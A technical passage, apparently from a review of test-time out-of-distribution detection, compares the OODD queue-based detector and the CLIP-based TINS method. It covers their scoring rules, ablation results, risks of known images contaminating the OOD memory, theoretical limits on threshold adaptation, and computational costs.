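OODD was much better than KNN on far OOD images but slightly worse on near ones in two of the four cases. The least familiar ID images have about the same $S_{\text{in}}$ as many near OOD images, so the queue probably collects both. Most of OODD's gain comes from the queue. On 200 ImageNet classes, adding only the queue to a basic KNN detector lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 30.35% to 21.47%.

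In one test, a CIFAR-100 classifier received textures, Places365 scenes and house numbers one after another, in three orders. The table shows FPR95 for each source by its position in the stream.

| Position | Textures | Places365 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without OODD | 53.56% | 60.70% | 51.75% |
| First | 35.33% | 50.60% | 8.12% |
| Second | 42.40% | 53.61% | 17.76% |
| Third | 45.42% | 58.63% | 18.68% |

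OODD helped in every position, but less for sources that arrived later, probably because of its admission rule. An entry leaves the queue only when a less familiar image arrives, so images of house numbers can stay in the queue long after the last one has appeared. Admission also becomes harder over time, so the queue could nearly stop changing in a long deployment.

### How TINS learns a description

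TINS works with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar features. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features $v$ with the text features $t_k$ of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match. TINS changes neither the networks nor these phrases, so the labels CLIP assigns can't change.

TINS begins with 2,000 "negative labels", words from the English database WordNet whose text features are far from the known classes. It represents each known class $c$ by a prototype $\mu_c$, the average features of 16 training images. In its simplest form, the score is

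$$S(v) = \frac{P}{P+N}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,v\cdot t_k/0.01}, \qquad N = \sum_{t^-} e^{\,v\cdot t^-/0.01},$$

where $t^-$ runs over the text features of the negative labels.

A list of words chosen in advance may not match the unfamiliar images that arrive. When an image scores below 0.3, TINS therefore learns a new description from it. The description consists of "a photo of" followed by an invented word, and TINS adjusts the numbers that represent this word in 30 training steps. It starts from the negative label that already fits best and minimises

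$$L = 1 - \cos(t^-, v) + \frac{0.3}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\big(1+\cos(t^-, \mu_c)\big).$$

The first part pulls the description towards the image, and the sum pushes it away from the known classes. TINS then discards the description if it is at least as similar to any class prototype as that class's own name is. Otherwise, TINS adds the description to a bank of up to 2,000 and scores the image again. This second score tends to indicate an outlier again, even when the image belongs to a known class, because the new description came from the same image.

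Once the bank is full, TINS keeps the descriptions least similar to the known classes and moves the rest to a buffer, which does not affect the scores. When the buffer reaches 2,000 descriptions, TINS combines the half least similar to the known classes with the bank, draws 2,000 descriptions at random from the combined set to form the new bank, and empties the buffer. This allows descriptions from newer sources to enter the bank even if they are closer to the known classes than older ones.

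### Keeping the scores of known images high

Each new description increases $N$ for every image. Suppose that "dog" is the only class and that a wolf has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to the only negative label. Its score is 0.95. If TINS has already learned a description from an earlier wolf, and this wolf has a similarity of 0.27 to that description, its score falls to 0.12. But the description also lowers the scores of dogs. If a dog has similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.22 to the negative label and 0.27 to the wolf description, its score falls from almost 1 to 0.73.

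To limit this effect, TINS randomly divides the negative labels and learned descriptions into $G$ equal groups. It averages within each group instead of adding, and then averages the group scores:

$$S_{\text{group}}(v) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{P}{P+A_g}.$$

Here $A_g$ is $K$ times the average of $e^{\,v\cdot t^-/0.01}$ in group $g$. Dividing the descriptions randomly helps spread the matching ones across groups, which makes an OOD image easier to reject. If one group contained them all, only that group's score would fall. For example, with $P = 1$ and two groups, the overall score is 0.55 when the values of $A_g$ are 10 and 0, but 0.17 when they are 5 and 5.

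Yang, Feng and colleagues measured the effect of each part using ImageNet as the known set. They averaged FPR95 over iNaturalist (plants and animals), two scene collections, and textures.

| Parts used | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Learned descriptions only | 44.32% |
| With groups | 24.00% |
| With groups in random order | 9.87% |
| With random groups and the separation term | 6.68% |
| With the buffer as well (full TINS) | 6.72% |

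Learning descriptions without these safeguards gave worse results than NegLabel, an earlier method that uses a fixed word list and had an FPR95 of 25.40%. The separation term, which is meant to keep known content out of the bank, improved FPR95 by about three points, while random grouping made a much larger difference.

With the same CLIP model and test sets, adding OODD's dictionary to NegLabel gave an FPR95 of 18.79%. InterNeg, which also learns descriptions and uses 16 training images per class, had an FPR95 of 14.04%. On near OOD images, the FPR95 gap between TINS (57.88%) and InterNeg (65.43%) was about the same in points. However, both methods still accepted most of these images as known classes, and their AUROCs were almost equal (82.65% for TINS and 82.20% for InterNeg).

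The descriptions learned in the bank seem to harm the scores of known images less in TINS than in InterNeg. When all ID images arrived before any OOD images, FPR95 was 3.55% for TINS and 4.08% for InterNeg. When the OOD images came first, so that the detectors had learned from them before scoring the ID images, FPR95 was 5.57% for TINS and 9.11% for InterNeg.

Outliers were harder to detect when they were rare. With SUN scenes as the OOD images, FPR95 was 2.47% when there were equal numbers of ID and OOD images, but 12.22% when there were 50 ID images per OOD image. InterNeg's FPR95 at the 50-to-1 ratio was 15.66%.

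TINS also did worse on later sources when the four OOD sets arrived in sequence and the bank carried over. FPR95 on the textures set was 10.09% when it came first and 22.84% when it came last. Without the buffer, the figure for coming last was 37.18%. Averaged over four orders and all four sets, the buffer lowered FPR95 from 14.11% to 9.60%.

### How the detector can still drift

The FPR95 and AUROC figures above do not show how many more known images a fixed threshold rejects once some known images have entered the OOD memory.

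The queue is more likely to take in ID images when outliers are scarce. *OODD* reports that detection declines with a very large queue because ID images accumulate in it. One of its tests mixed 10,000 ID images with only 100 OOD images, so a queue with 2,048 places could hold at most 100 true outliers, and the rest would have to be ID images or crops of them.

Balachandran tested a detector modelled on OODD and found severe contamination, but unlike OODD, that detector admits a fixed share of every batch and uses an admission score that depends on the stored OOD features. OODD admits images by $S_{\text{in}}$ alone, so wrongly admitting one image does not make further wrong admissions more likely.

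When outliers were rare, wrong admissions occurred mainly because the rule had to admit something even from batches without outliers. With 1% OOD images, about 94% of admissions to a clean bank were already wrong, and feedback from a contaminated bank barely raised that share. OODD's queue could have a similar problem, because it admits images that are less familiar than those already stored, even if they are not unfamiliar in absolute terms. TINS has an absolute limit, a score of 0.3, but that score depends on the bank, so feedback is still possible.

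Some detectors store only images that look familiar, as AUTO's memory does. *PROTON* (2026), a detector for medical image-text models, adds an image's features to its bank only if the model classifies the image confidently. This excludes many OOD images, but it also excludes difficult images of known classes.

Freezing the detector does not guarantee a stable rejection rate either. Balachandran set thresholds on training images so that detectors would reject 10% of ID images, and they rejected 19.4% of the ID test images. Updating the threshold from unlabelled images can help, but Balachandran proves that it has a limit. Suppose the stream contains a share $\pi$ of OOD images that look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ID images. A threshold that catches a share $q$ of these OOD images also rejects $0.1q$ of the ID images, so it rejects

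$$\pi q + (1-\pi)\,0.1q$$

of the whole stream. The same stream could contain only known images, some of which have become more unusual. To reject at most 10% of known images in that case too, the detector must keep this total at or below 0.1. With $\pi = 0.05$, it can then catch at most 69% of the outliers. No method can do better from the unlabelled stream alone, because the two cases look identical.

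### A frozen network in factory inspection

*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, 2026) provides some support from a different task, a benchmark in which a detector must find defective products after learning several product types in turn. Its method, DINOSaur, keeps a vision transformer frozen and stores features of defect-free products in a separate memory for each type. For each test image, it selects the memory whose average image features are closest to the image's own, then compares each small patch with stored features from nearby positions. The largest mismatch is the image's score.

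Forgetting here means the drop from a task's best earlier AUROC to its final AUROC, averaged over the earlier tasks. DINOSaur showed no forgetting on 15 product types, where its AUROC was 96.8%, or on five types with missing or misplaced parts as well as surface defects, where it was 76.8%. PatchCore also used a frozen network but kept one shared memory. It forgot 2.3 points on the first set and 3.8 on the second, even though it could replay 100 earlier images. Freezing the network was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting in the detector.

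This result is weak evidence of how OODD or TINS would perform in a mixed stream. DINOSaur filled its memories with images known to be free of defects, so difficult or mislabelled images could not contaminate them. The benchmark also did not measure classification into known classes.

### Costs and limits

The ID dictionary can take up a lot of memory. For ImageNet, OODD stores features from half of the 1.28 million training images, or about 5 GB at 2,048 32-bit numbers per image. The queue adds about 17 MB. OODD scores the 200-class ImageNet test in 10.13 seconds, which is faster than KNN (30.17 seconds) but slower than using the largest logit (1.45 seconds).

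TINS needs more computation because it learns during use. Raising the number of training steps per suspected outlier from 0 to 40 lowered FPR95 from 21.80% to 6.66%, but cut the speed from 263 to 105 images per second on a fast graphics card. The training steps also required as much as 2,076 MB of extra memory.

Both methods depend on features that they cannot improve. If the network gives wolves and dogs nearly the same features, storing wolf features also lowers the scores of dogs. On near-OOD images for the full ImageNet, OODD's AUROC was 72.66%, compared with 76.46% when the largest logit was the score. Balachandran found that even a clean dictionary of OOD features made detection worse when the features were rescaled to remove their correlations. OODD, by contrast, made large gains on far-OOD images. The different features and scoring rules may explain the disagreement.

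A fixed classifier also can't adapt to covariate shift. In AUTO's tests, the unmodified CIFAR-100 network mislabelled most corrupted images, and Tent corrected many of those labels. The detector may also do badly, because foggy leaves that look unlike the stored ID features could enter OODD's queue and lower the scores of other foggy leaves. In the factory benchmark, every method had an AUROC close to 50% on rotated, shifted and distorted images, so DINOSaur's low forgetting (1.3 points) was of little use.

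TINS detected OOD images well when the known images were sketches, with an FPR95 of 2.03%. But Yang, Feng and colleagues built the class prototypes from four labelled sketches per class, so the detector had examples of the new style before the test began. They did not report how many of the sketches CLIP labelled correctly.
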